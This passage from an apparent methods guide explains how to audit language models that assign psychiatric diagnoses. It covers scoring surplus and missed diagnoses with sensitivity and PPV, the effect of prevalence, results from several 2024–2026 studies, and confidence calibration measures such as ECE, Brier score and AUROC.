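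Zhu recommends reporting both error rates for each line of the checklist, which also shows which lines to rewrite. Five of the 130 scorable lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors. For psychiatric labels, this would mean reporting both rates for each criterion, since a judge may assess insomnia well but loss of interest badly.

Those rates also allow a correction. Let $a$ be the share of unsupported matches that the judge passes, and $r$ the share of supported ones that it rejects. If the true share of unsupported matches is $p$, the judge will flag a share $q = p(1-a) + (1-p)r$, and therefore

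$$p = \frac{q - r}{1 - a - r}$$

Suppose a judge passes 40% of the unsupported matches, rejects 5% of the supported ones and flags 20% overall. The corrected estimate is $0.15 / 0.55$, or 27%. The correction works only if the judge is fairly good. If it missed 85% of the unsupported matches, roughly the share of fabrications that GPT-5 missed, the denominator would shrink to 0.10, and an error of one percentage point in $q$ would move the estimate by ten points.

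Estimating $a$ requires many matches that people have found to be unsupported. If a judge catches 45 of 50, its true detection rate could be from 79% to 96%. As with insufficient notes, the auditor should collect these matches deliberately, from the same kinds of text and model output as the audit, and include statements about relatives, past episodes, partial denials and retractions. The estimate holds only for the exact setup tested. When Lin ran the same model, Qwen2.5 7B, in a compressed form with different software, a median of 21% of its screening decisions changed.

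## Counting surplus and missed diagnoses

An auditor who has checked a model's evidence symptom by symptom still has to score its diagnoses. Patients often have more than one disorder and models often name several, so scoring means comparing the model's list of diagnoses with the patient's.

### Scoring a list

Suppose clinicians diagnosed a patient with major depressive disorder and alcohol use disorder, and a model names major depressive disorder, generalized anxiety disorder and PTSD. The model got depression right, added two surplus diagnoses and missed the alcohol use disorder. With $TP$ for right diagnoses, $FP$ for surplus ones and $FN$ for missed ones,

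$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{PPV} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{1}{3}$$

An auditor needs both sensitivity and PPV. A model that listed every disorder in the manual would have perfect sensitivity despite its many surplus diagnoses, and one that named only the most obvious disorder in each case could have a high PPV while missing the others.

The same answer can score well on accuracy. If the auditor checks whether the model and the clinicians agree on each of 20 disorders, they agree on depression and on the 16 disorders that neither named, which gives an accuracy of 85%. With a list of 100 disorders, the accuracy rises to 97%, although two of the model's three diagnoses are still wrong. Counting an answer as correct whenever it includes the right diagnosis is no better, because surplus diagnoses then don't lower the score.

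Before counting, the auditor has to decide what counts as naming a diagnosis. This is easy if the prompt asks for a plain list and harder if the model writes paragraphs. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a study from general medicine, used an LLM judge to decide whether generated text asserted that a patient had a particular diagnosis. The judge missed no asserted diagnoses, but 19 of its 51 positive verdicts were wrong, and in 15 of those 19 it had cited only symptoms. A judge that makes the same mistake with psychiatric answers, such as counting a mention of low mood and poor sleep as a diagnosis of depression, will overstate over-diagnosis.

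### Four models on 106 teaching cases

In *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*, Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026) scored lists in this way at the University of California, San Francisco. They used 106 cases from the DSM-5-TR's companion casebook, and the cases' authors had assigned them 163 diagnoses. The zero-shot prompt asked for the diagnoses that applied to the patient and told the model to leave out incorrect or merely possible ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 answered directly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-pro generated reasoning first.

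| Model | Diagnoses given | Right | Surplus | Missed | Pooled sensitivity | Pooled PPV | Per-case PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 257 | 124 | 133 | 39 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 233 | 125 | 108 | 38 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 213 | 127 | 86 | 36 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| o3-pro | 183 | 135 | 48 | 28 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The four models found similar shares of the reference diagnoses, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost three times as many surplus diagnoses as o3-pro, and more than half of its diagnoses were wrong. Judged by sensitivity alone, the models would have seemed about equally good. In Sarma and colleagues' statistical analysis, which diagnoses the models missed depended mostly on the case, while the share of surplus diagnoses depended about as much on the model and prompt as on the case.

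The last two columns differ because they average differently. Pooled PPV counts every diagnosis once, so Gemini 2.5 Flash's is 124/257. Per-case PPV is the average of the scores for each case, so every case counts equally. For example, if one answer lists a single diagnosis, which is right, and another lists five, of which one is right, the per-case scores are 1.0 and 0.2, which average 0.6. But only two of the six diagnoses are right, so the pooled PPV is 0.33. Pooling gives longer lists more weight, and the per-case average was higher for all four models because their longer lists tended to contain a larger share of errors.

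Pooled PPV better indicates how far to trust a diagnosis picked from the model's output, while per-case PPV describes what happens to the average patient. Sarma and colleagues based their comparisons on per-case PPV but also published the raw counts needed to calculate pooled PPV.

Empty lists need a separate scoring rule because their PPV is zero divided by zero. Google's content filter blocked two cases, which the team treated as empty lists. The paper nevertheless says that PPV was never undefined, so it is unclear how the team counted these two cases in the averages. They could shift a per-case average by at most two percentage points.

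Other choices probably made the models look more accurate. Sarma and colleagues ignored severity and other qualifiers, and merged most forms of dementia and related disorders into one category, to give the models the best chance of a match. The casebook may also have been in the models' training data. When the researchers gave the models the opening of each case and asked for the next sentences, none reproduced a sentence exactly. This makes word-for-word memorization unlikely, though a model could still have learned from discussions of the cases.

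### Eliminating diagnoses in pairs

Sarma and colleagues also tested a way to shorten the lists, which they call self-verification. In earlier work they had used decision trees written by experts. For self-verification, they take two diagnoses from the model's list and ask the same model, in a fresh prompt, whether the patient needs both or whether one explains the other better. If the model keeps only one, they remove the other from the list. They repeat this with the next pair until they have compared all the pairs or only one diagnosis remains.

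It can only remove diagnoses, so the published counts show what each model discarded.

| Model | Removed | Of these, surplus | Of these, right | Pooled PPV before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57 | 54 | 3 | 0.48, 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41 | 36 | 5 | 0.54, 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 19 | 6 | 0.60, 0.64 |
| o3-pro | 17 | 8 | 9 | 0.74, 0.76 |

This was an excellent tradeoff for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 18 surplus diagnoses removed for every right one. It was a poor one for o3-pro because the filter removed more right diagnoses than surplus ones. The filter still did better than removing diagnoses at random, since only about a quarter of o3-pro's diagnoses were wrong to begin with. Sarma and colleagues describe o3-pro with self-verification as the best combination, and it did have the highest PPV, but someone who worries more about missed disorders would prefer o3-pro without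 it.

Across all models, self-verification and using a reasoning model each raised PPV statistically significantly, but neither significantly changed sensitivity. The analysis found no statistically significant evidence that self-verification helped reasoning models less than other models. The team notes that the study may have been too small to detect such a difference, and in the raw counts, self-verification did appear to help reasoning models less.

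The printed template for these comparisons has slots for the names of two diagnoses but none for the case description. If the models received only the names, they were judging which disorders usually occur together or explain each other. That could remove many duplicates but couldn't catch a diagnosis that the case description doesn't support. The procedure also needs at least two diagnoses, so a single wrong diagnosis always remains, and the model can never conclude that the patient has no disorder.

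For one of the 106 cases, the reference answer was no diagnosis, but every model gave at least one. This is weaker evidence of overdiagnosis than it seems, because the prompt opened by saying that the case described a patient "with one or more psychiatric DSM-5-TR diagnoses", which was false for this patient. A single case also can't provide an error rate.

Sensitivity is undefined for a case with no disorder. Sarma and colleagues set it to zero, reasoning that every model had given a false diagnosis. As a general rule this would be unfair, because a model that correctly named no disorder would also get zero. An auditor with many such cases should leave them out of the sensitivity figure and report separately how often the model named a disorder in them.

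### How prevalence changes PPV

Most people who ask a chatbot about a bad week do not resemble the patients in a casebook. To predict how a model would perform with them, an auditor needs the model's specificity (the share of people without a disorder whom it correctly identifies as not having it) and the disorder's prevalence (the share of the group that has it).

Suppose a model checks for one disorder with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.80, and 100 people in a group of 1,000 have the disorder. The model finds 80 of them. It also wrongly flags a fifth of the other 900, which is 180 people. Of the 260 people with a positive result, 80 have the disorder, so the PPV is 0.31. In general,

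$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

| Prevalence | Rightly flagged, per 1,000 | Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 160 | 160 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 0.17 |
| 1% | 8 | 198 | 0.04 |

The model performs equally well in every row, with an accuracy of 80%. Only the share of people who have the condition changes. In the bottom row, a program that answered "no" to everyone would be 99% accurate.

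Teaching cases understate over-diagnosis because nearly all of the patients have a disorder. A program that diagnosed a disorder in everyone would be correct for 105 of the casebook's 106 patients, but wrong for four in five people in a group where only one in five has a disorder. A surplus diagnosis in the casebook is usually an extra label for someone who does have a disorder, so the scores are almost no help in estimating how often the model would label a healthy person.

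Diagnosing healthy users could greatly lower a model's PPV. As a rough calculation, suppose that o3-pro performed on ill users as it did on the teaching cases and gave one diagnosis to a fifth of healthy users. The one-fifth rate is invented, since nobody measured it. If 100 of 1,000 users were ill, they would get about 127 right diagnoses and 45 wrong ones, and the healthy users would get another 180 wrong ones. The model's pooled PPV would fall from 0.74 to 0.36. Sarma and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to groups with low prevalence, such as internet users who diagnose themselves. The teaching cases also contain more information than clinicians usually have, which probably helped the models.

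### Hospital records from six centres

The same effect appears within a single study of real records. *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models on the admission notes of 9,923 inpatients at six Chinese psychiatric centres. The zero-shot prompt, written in Chinese, asked for the most likely diagnosis, which was then compared with the diagnosis at discharge. GPT-4.0 matched the discharge diagnosis exactly in 71.7% of cases, GLM-4-Plus in 69.3% and GPT-3.5 in 68.8%. Another 16.3% of GPT-4.0's answers were close, for instance naming a mood disorder without the right type of episode, and 12.0% were wrong.

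Only eight of these patients had autism or a related developmental disorder. When near matches are counted as correct, GPT-4.0 identified all eight, but its PPV for the category was 0.308. This implies that it gave such a label to about 26 patients, 18 of them wrongly. Those 18 came from more than 9,900 patients without such a disorder, so the specificity was about 99.8%. Most of the labels were still wrong because these disorders were so rare in the sample.

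Most of the 18 had a behavioural disorder that begins in childhood, such as attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Sun and colleagues suggest that the model relied on general descriptions of impulsive or socially difficult behaviour when the notes lacked more specific detail. GPT-4.0 made the opposite error in the childhood behavioural category, where its PPV was 0.96 but it found only 59% of the patients.

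When a prompt requires exactly one diagnosis and every patient has one, each wrong answer adds a surplus diagnosis to one category and a missed diagnosis to another. The two totals are always equal, so readers cannot tell from the overall score whether a model over-diagnoses. This study also included no patients without a psychiatric disorder, and the team excluded 2,896 records that were incomplete or had an unclear diagnosis, the kind most likely to lead a model to guess.

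The 71.7% is hard to interpret for other reasons. The team removed the admission diagnosis from the notes but left in the names of drugs, which helped the models because a mention of lithium points strongly to bipolar disorder. But the models were also at a disadvantage, because they had only the notes, while the doctors who wrote the discharge diagnosis had observed the patient on the ward. Sun and colleagues did not test how well psychiatrists would do with the same notes.

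### High accuracy and missed diagnoses

Models also miss disorders, and accuracy can hide that too. In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, Zhu, Korhummel, Jin and Coifman tested LLaMA 3, DeepSeek, GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini on interviews with 555 adults. Participants talked about the previous day, good and bad events in their lives, and times they had felt accepted or rejected. The interviewers did not ask about symptoms. Each participant separately completed the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM, which supplied the reference diagnoses. Each zero-shot prompt asked about one condition and required a short rationale followed by "yes" or "no".

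The table compares the models with a program that gives everyone the more common answer without reading the interview.

| Condition | Participants who had it | Accuracy of the fixed answer | Accuracy of the five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety disorder | 27.0% | 0.73 ("no") | 0.49–0.72 |
| Depression | 14.6% | 0.85 ("no") | 0.77–0.86 |
| PTSD | 22.5% | 0.77 ("no") | 0.65–0.81 |
| Any current disorder | 51.7% | 0.52 ("yes") | 0.57–0.65 |

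An accuracy of 0.86 for depression is barely better than the 0.85 scored by answering "no" every time. For anxiety, no model reached the score of that fixed answer. The models did extract some information from the interviews. The team reports Matthews correlation coefficients from 0.16 to 0.38, where 0 means the answers are unrelated to the reference and 1 means they match it perfectly.

Comparisons between groups have the same problem. All five models were more accurate about depression in men than in women. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy was 0.91 for men and 0.82 for women. The models may recognise depression better in men, but a model that mostly answers "no" would also show such a gap if fewer of the men were depressed, even if it recognised depression equally well in both groups.

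To find out why GPT-4.1 Mini missed cases, the team counted certain terms in its rationales. The rationales averaged 6.3 symptom terms for participants whose PTSD the model missed and 4.7 for those whose PTSD it detected. For anxiety, the averages were 4.2 and 3.5, and the rationales for missed cases also had more terms about coping, social support and preserved functioning (1.3 against 0.7). For depression, the main difference was that the rationales for missed cases mentioned impairment less often.

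The team thinks the model wrote down the symptoms and then discounted them because the person seemed to be coping. This would be a serious weakness in a screening tool, since people with PTSD can have steady jobs and supportive families. The chatbot made the opposite error with the invented post, where it ignored "work is fine".

Another possible explanation is that the counts include symptoms the model was ruling out. The program searched for words such as "flashbacks" and "hopelessness", and the paper mentions no step that excludes denials. Its sample rationale reports no clear signs of low mood, anhedonia or hopelessness and ends in a "no", but a word search would find three symptoms in it. If GPT-4.1 Mini tends to list the symptoms it is ruling out, its "no" answers will contain more symptom words, whether or not it detected any real symptoms. The regressions also fit this explanation,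 because more symptom words were associated with fewer "yes" answers for anxiety, depression and PTSD across all participants. Deciding between the two explanations would require reading the rationales for the missed cases.

The evidence about coping is somewhat firmer. For all four conditions, the model answered "no" more often when its rationale mentioned coping, support or good functioning. Such language also went with fewer diagnoses in the structured interview, and the DSM requires distress or impairment for most diagnoses, so it was reasonable for the model to take these factors into account. For depression, though, the language was more strongly associated with the model's answers than with the interview diagnoses (standardised coefficients of −0.78 and −0.48). This would be expected if the model gave these factors too much weight, but also because the words came from the model's own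 explanations.

Language models also miss disorders outside psychiatry. In *SUP-MIMIC* (2026), a general medical benchmark with contradictory evidence, nearly all the models recognised healthy cases much better than diseased ones.

### When one diagnosis is right and when two remain open

The studies so far used different prompts, models and patients, so they can't show whether surplus and missed diagnoses come from the same models. *MentalBench* allows a more direct comparison. It turns the DSM-5 criteria for 23 disorders into formal rules, which a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist checked. Three language models then wrote 24,750 synthetic cases from those rules, each with four diagnoses to choose from.

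Most of the cases involve two disorders with overlapping symptoms. In one set, a nurse feels low, smells something rotting that nobody else can smell, and believes in a special gift for healing. If the smell and the belief persist when the low mood lifts, the benchmark's answer is schizophrenia. If they disappear on good days, the answer is major depression with psychotic features. The benchmark has 13,050 settled cases like these. It also has 6,525 open cases, where the account leaves out the deciding fact and the expected answer is both diagnoses.

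The models had to choose one or more answers, and a response counted as correct only if it matched the expected set exactly. In a settled case, the expected set contains one diagnosis, so subtracting the share of exact matches from the share of responses that included the right diagnosis gives the share that also added a surplus one.

| Model | Open cases, exact match | Settled cases, exact match | Settled cases, right diagnosis plus a surplus one |
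|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.5% | 9.2% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 54.2% | 28.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.2% | 59.8% | 34% |
| GPT-5.1 | 22.5% | 70.3% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.0% | 74.8% | 18% |

Gemma 3 27B almost always included the right diagnosis in settled cases, but it usually over-diagnosed by adding another that the text had ruled out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually gave only one diagnosis. This worked well in settled cases, but in open cases, which had two expected diagnoses, it found only 58% of them. A model that always named exactly one of the two would find 50%.

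A high score on one kind of case is therefore weak evidence of good judgment. A program that always chose exactly one diagnosis could do very well on the settled cases but would fail every open one. The overall ranking also depends on the mix of cases. *MentalBench* has twice as many settled cases as open ones, which favours models that choose a single answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first overall with 62.7%. If the score included only these two kinds of case, weighted equally, Gemini 2.5 Pro would lead with 47.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be fourth.

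The wording of the question also affects how many diagnoses a model gives. Models that did well on the settled cases when told to choose one answer struggled when told to choose "one or more" or when asked for every diagnosis consistent with the patient's presentation. The difference shows that they usually ranked the right diagnosis first but had trouble deciding when to stop adding others. Their better results with a single answer don't show that they had learned to exclude a disorder, because the instruction to choose one removes surplus diagnoses automatically.

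Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of the failures on open cases. The models had to decide whether a single diagnosis or multiple diagnoses were "correct". In one printed example, the expected answer is both major depressive disorder and bipolar I disorder, but under the DSM nobody can have both, because a history of mania rules out major depressive disorder. A model that chose one of them may have been answering which disorder the patient has, while the expected answer lists the disorders that the evidence leaves possible.

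The cases are also a poor test of whether a diagnosis has enough support. The team deliberately kept many accounts below the manual's thresholds to imitate the way patients talk. The printed outline for a settled case of major depression contains four symptoms, one fewer than the DSM requires. The nurse labelled with schizophrenia has been unwell for about two months, but the DSM-5 requires six. A careful reader could object to both labels, but none of the four answer options is that the evidence is insufficient. *MentalBench* is therefore better evidence of how models choose between disorders than of whether they recognise when no diagnosis is justified yet.

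### When worked examples increased false positives

Hengle, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) found in *Still Not Quite There!* that worked examples in the prompt could make over-diagnosis worse. They had psychologists label 2,876 Reddit posts for depression, anxiety, both or neither. The posts came from people who had disclosed such a disorder at some point, and the team favoured posts with emotional language, so the posts with neither label were hard cases, often about sadness or worry that fell short of a disorder. The psychologists agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.62 for depression and 0.44 for anxiety.

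The team compared a zero-shot prompt with a few-shot one, which added labeled posts as examples. GPT-4's results changed as follows.

| GPT-4 | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed posts found | 93.5% | 98.9% |
| Non-depressed posts recognised | 42.9% | 24.7% |
| PPV for depression | 66.7% | 61.6% |
| Anxious posts found | 83.0% | 90.6% |
| Non-anxious posts recognised | 75.8% | 60.9% |
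| PPV for anxiety | 52.5% | 42.8% |

With examples in the prompt, GPT-4 missed fewer cases but labeled many more people whose posts showed no sign of the disorder. The few-shot and zero-shot prompts led to different depression labels for 334 posts. The zero-shot label was right for 241 of these, and in 237 of the 241 the writer was not depressed. Hengle and colleagues noticed that with the few-shot prompt, GPT-4 often labeled slight anxiety as an anxiety disorder.

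Other models did not follow the same pattern. With examples, GPT-3.5 recognised slightly more of the non-depressed posts (28.9%, up from 24.9%) and fewer of the non-anxious ones. Llama 2 13B recognised far more of the non-depressed posts (79%, up from 27%) but far fewer of the depressed ones (19%, down from 88%). The experiment supports a warning about particular examples and models, but it does not show that few-shot prompts increase over-diagnosis in general.

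Hengle and colleagues list the use of GPT-3.5 to label the examples among the possible causes of the problem. Zero-shot GPT-3.5 correctly identified 24.9% of the non-depressed posts, and GPT-4 identified almost the same share, 24.7%, after seeing examples that GPT-3.5 had labeled. The match could be a coincidence, especially since the team had tuned the prompt that produced those labels. But a model that copies the labeling patterns in its examples will also copy any over-diagnosis, so anyone who adds examples to a prompt should have clinicians label them first and include posts that warrant no diagnosis.

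## Measuring whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A surplus diagnosis does less harm if the reader can tell that it is doubtful. The chatbot labeled the invented post with "90% confidence", which a worried writer could reasonably take to mean that the label is almost certainly right. An auditor can test such numbers by checking the labels against the reference. About nine in ten of the labels that a model gives with 90% confidence should be right, and its wrong labels should tend to have lower confidence than its right ones.

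### Where a confidence figure comes from

Researchers estimate a model's confidence from the confidence it states, the probabilities of its tokens, or the consistency of its answers across repeated runs. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) uses these three categories for medical consultations.

Stated confidence is a number or phrase in the model's answer. Any chatbot will supply it on request, and apart from hedges and refusals, it is usually the only sign of confidence a user sees. Phrases are harder to score than numbers because the auditor has to give each one a value. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists mean probabilities for phrases that GPT-4o used on science questions, with 0.71 for "I think" and 0.68 for "almost certain", an order few people would expect. Models also drop hedges when they rewrite other people's text. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested three models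 on 1,200 clinical documents and found that they often turned tentative diagnoses into definite ones.

Token probabilities are available for open models and through some commercial interfaces, but users of chat apps don't see them. Most diagnoses take several tokens, so the auditor has to combine several probabilities. Suppose a model gives "major" a probability of 0.50, "depressive" 0.98 and "disorder" 0.99. Their product is 0.49, and their geometric mean is 0.79. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the geometric mean so that long answers don't score lower just because they have more tokens. Asking for a one-token answer such as "yes" or "no" avoids the problem. If the model writes its reasoning first, the label's probability may be close to 1 simply because the preceding text already supports that label.

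To measure agreement, the auditor runs the same prompt several times and takes the share of runs that give the most common answer. If seven of ten runs give depression, the confidence is 0.7. Anyone can do this with any model whose settings allow the answers to vary, but it takes ten times as much computation as a single run. Agreement can be high even when the answers are wrong. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used this measure on general clinical questions and found o1 and models from Google and DeepSeek overconfident.

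A model can be well calibrated by one of these signals and badly by another (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*), so an audit should name the signal it tested. Readers should also check what a psychiatric study means by "calibration", because at least two use the word for something other than comparing a confidence figure with accuracy. Presacan and colleagues use it for recognizing when the evidence is sufficient, and *MentalBench* uses it for giving the right number of diagnoses.

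### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual summary of the gap between confidence and accuracy. The auditor sorts the labels into bins by confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its labels that are right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N} \left| \text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m \right|$$

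Here $n_m$ is the number of labels in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of labels. If a model gives ten labels at 90% confidence and six are right, all ten fall in one bin with a gap of 0.30, so the ECE is 0.30.

The Brier score works on single labels. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2 = \frac{6 \times (0.9-1)^2 + 4 \times (0.9-0)^2}{10} = 0.33$$

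Lower is better for both measures. If the model gave the same ten labels at 60% confidence each, the ECE would fall to 0 and the Brier score to 0.24. But the confidence values would be useless for deciding which labels to trust, because they would be the same for right and wrong labels.

Discrimination is the tendency of right labels to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means it is perfect.

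| Confidence given to ten labels, six of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% for all | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 80% for the right ones, 30% for the wrong ones | 0.24 | 0.06 | 1.0 |

The confidence figures in the bottom row are the most useful, since a reader could discard every label below 50% and keep only correct ones. Yet their ECE is much worse than that of the constant 60%. AUROC does not measure calibration. It depends only on the ranking, so adding ten points to every figure would leave it unchanged. An audit should therefore report both ECE and AUROC, with the Brier score as a useful single number because it responds to both calibration and discrimination.

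ECE also depends on bin width. If the auditor put all ten labels from the bottom row into one wide bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 60%, and the ECE would drop from 0.24 to 0. Narrow bins hold fewer labels, so chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. For a model perfectly calibrated at 70%, the average gap in a bin of ten labels is still about 0.11.

None of these measures shows whether the text supports a label. In a clinic where 90% of patients have depression, a program that answered "depression, 90%" for every patient without reading anything would have an ECE of 0. If 10% of the people using a public website had depression, the same program's ECE there would be 0.80. A model that is calibrated for one group may be miscalibrated for another, so an auditor should measure calibration on the group that will use the model.

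### Keeping only the confident cases

With good confidence figures, a clinic could accept a model's confident labels and send the rest to a person. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DepressLLM* on 740 people who had each described a happy memory and a painful one. The model had to predict whether each person scored at least 5 on the PHQ-9, which has the PHQ-8's eight questions plus one about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. That is a low threshold, since 5 marks mild symptoms and the usual cutoff is 10.

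DepressLLM is not a zero-shot system. Moon and colleagues trained several existing models, including GPT-4.1, on about 3,000 other transcripts with known scores. Each trained model predicts the score, and the team reads the probability $p(s)$ that it assigns to every possible score $s$ from 0 to 27. They add up the probabilities at or above the cutoff:

$$P(\text{depression}) = \sum_{s \geq 5} p(s), \qquad \text{confidence} = 2 \times |P(\text{depression}) - 0.5|$$

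A model that splits its probability between scores of 12 and 13 is uncertain about the exact score but quite certain that it is above 5. Adding the probabilities of the scores above 5 captures this. The resulting confidence is a margin and can't be read as the chance of being right. It is 0.5 when $P$ is 0.75, and 0 when $P$ is 0.5.

The team then discarded cases below a chosen confidence. The counts below come from the published percentages.

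| Minimum confidence | Cases kept | Share kept | Errors among them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 740 | 100% | 201 | 72.8% |
| 0.5 | 501 | 67.7% | 100 | 80.0% |
| 0.95 | 85 | 11.5% | 6 | 92.9% |

Setting aside the least confident third of cases removed half the errors. The model was right on only about 58% of those cases, so its confidence figures were clearly informative. But reaching 92.9% accuracy meant leaving almost nine in ten people without an answer. A claim of 93% accuracy "on confident cases" therefore means little without the share of cases answered, known as coverage. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), a general paper, compares methods by their error rates at the same coverage.

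Moon and colleagues call their confidence scores calibrated, but results in the highest-confidence group suggest some overconfidence. A margin of 0.95 corresponds to a probability of at least 97.5% for the chosen label, whereas accuracy in that group was 92.9% (95% interval roughly 85% to 97%). The scores are more useful for ranking cases than as literal probabilities.

Self-reported confidence did much worse. When the team asked the model how certain it was and kept only the cases above a confidence threshold, performance fell as the threshold rose. Using the probabilities of a "0" or "1" answer worked better than asking, but less well than adding up the score probabilities. In general medicine, token probabilities have a smaller advantage. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared them with self-reported confidence on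 2,487 exam questions, and token probabilities gave every model a lower Brier score. For GPT-4o, the scores were close, at 0.09 with token probabilities and 0.10 with self-reported confidence.

Anyone who sets a threshold should choose it on one set of cases and report its accuracy on another. Otherwise the threshold will partly reflect luck in the cases used to choose it.

### Other measurements in psychiatry

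Few studies of psychiatric labels report calibration at all, and those that do use quite different tasks.

Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, had GPT-5.6 Terra interview 81 simulated patients and write a report on each, with ranked diagnoses and a confidence rating of high, moderate or low. With a direct prompt, the model rated its confidence "high" for 46 patients, and its top diagnosis was wrong for 15 of them. The team also used the same model in a system called PsyCIDRA, which could look up diagnostic criteria and had to set out the evidence before naming a disorder. PsyCIDRA rated its confidence "high" for only five patients and was right for all five. It used "moderate" for 60 patients and was wrong for 19 of them.

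Answers marked "high" by the direct prompt and "moderate" by PsyCIDRA were about equally accurate, at 67% and 68%. Someone used to one system would therefore misread the other, even though both run on the same model. Within each system, though, answers given with higher confidence were right more often. The published totals imply that the direct prompt was right in only 11 of the 33 reports it marked below "high", and PsyCIDRA in 3 of the 12 it marked "low". All five answers that PsyCIDRA marked "high" were correct, but this is weak evidence that the label is reliable, because a true accuracy of 55% would still produce that result one time in twenty. The scoring was also strict, since 18 of the direct prompt's 39 misses were in the right family of disorders.

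In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) asked GPT-4.1-nano to state its confidence as a percentage. The study used 45 artificial cases in which the patient's memory or thinking problems came from either probable Alzheimer-type disease or depression, and varied how strongly the evidence favored each. The model saw each case with three prompt wordings, and 108 of the 135 trials had a right answer. It was right in 93.5% of these with an average confidence of 78.4%, so it was underconfident overall. Its ECE was 0.151, its Brier score 0.077 and its AUROC 0.876.

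The model did worse than its averages in cases that moderately favored Alzheimer-type disease but included some signs of depression. It was right in four of nine trials, at an average confidence of 72.8%, and all five errors were unsupported labels of depression. This result is only suggestive, because the nine trials came from three cases, and even nine independent trials would give an interval for accuracy of 19% to 73%. In the 27 trials where Nazzal deliberately balanced the evidence, average confidence ranged from 64% to 71% across case types. It should have been close to 50%, because there were two options and no reason to prefer either.

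Nazzal ran other models on the same cases. GPT-5-nano was right in 71.3% of trials and had an AUROC of only 0.644, while GPT-5 reached 0.919. GPT-5.5 made no mistakes, so its AUROC is undefined. Its average confidence was 78.6%, which gives it an ECE of 0.214, so ranking by ECE would put it below GPT-4.1-nano, which did make mistakes.

Calibration can also improve for reasons unrelated to evidence. In *Prompts Without Evidence* (Vu and Balloccu, 2026), small open models read the records of 701 people with major depression and 1,071 without it. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's token probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.376 and a Brier score of 0.370. Assigning everyone a 40% probability of depression would have given a Brier score of 0.24. When the prompt mentioned that a brain scan was available but didn't include it, the model's ECE fell to 0.164 and its Brier score to 0.178. The model's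 probability of depression rose for people both with and without the condition.

*Dep-LLM* (2026) uses token probabilities to judge a depression rationale as well as the label. The method assumes that the model's probabilities spread over many possible words when it is fabricating and concentrate on a few when it is not. This may not hold for the most common kind of fabrication in this field, a textbook symptom the patient never mentioned. "Fatigue" is a very predictable next word after "insomnia" whether or not the patient reported it, so a made-up symptom could well score as confident.

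### Why stated confidence is often too high

Research on the causes comes from mathematics, factual questions and other general tasks, so applying it to psychiatric labels is an extrapolation.

One likely cause of poor calibration is the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which this training made calibration worse. They also say that most benchmarks reward guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Developers who train toward such scores will get models that answer confidently. The two researchers found no calibration results in the published documentation of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so an auditor has to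 measure calibration directly.

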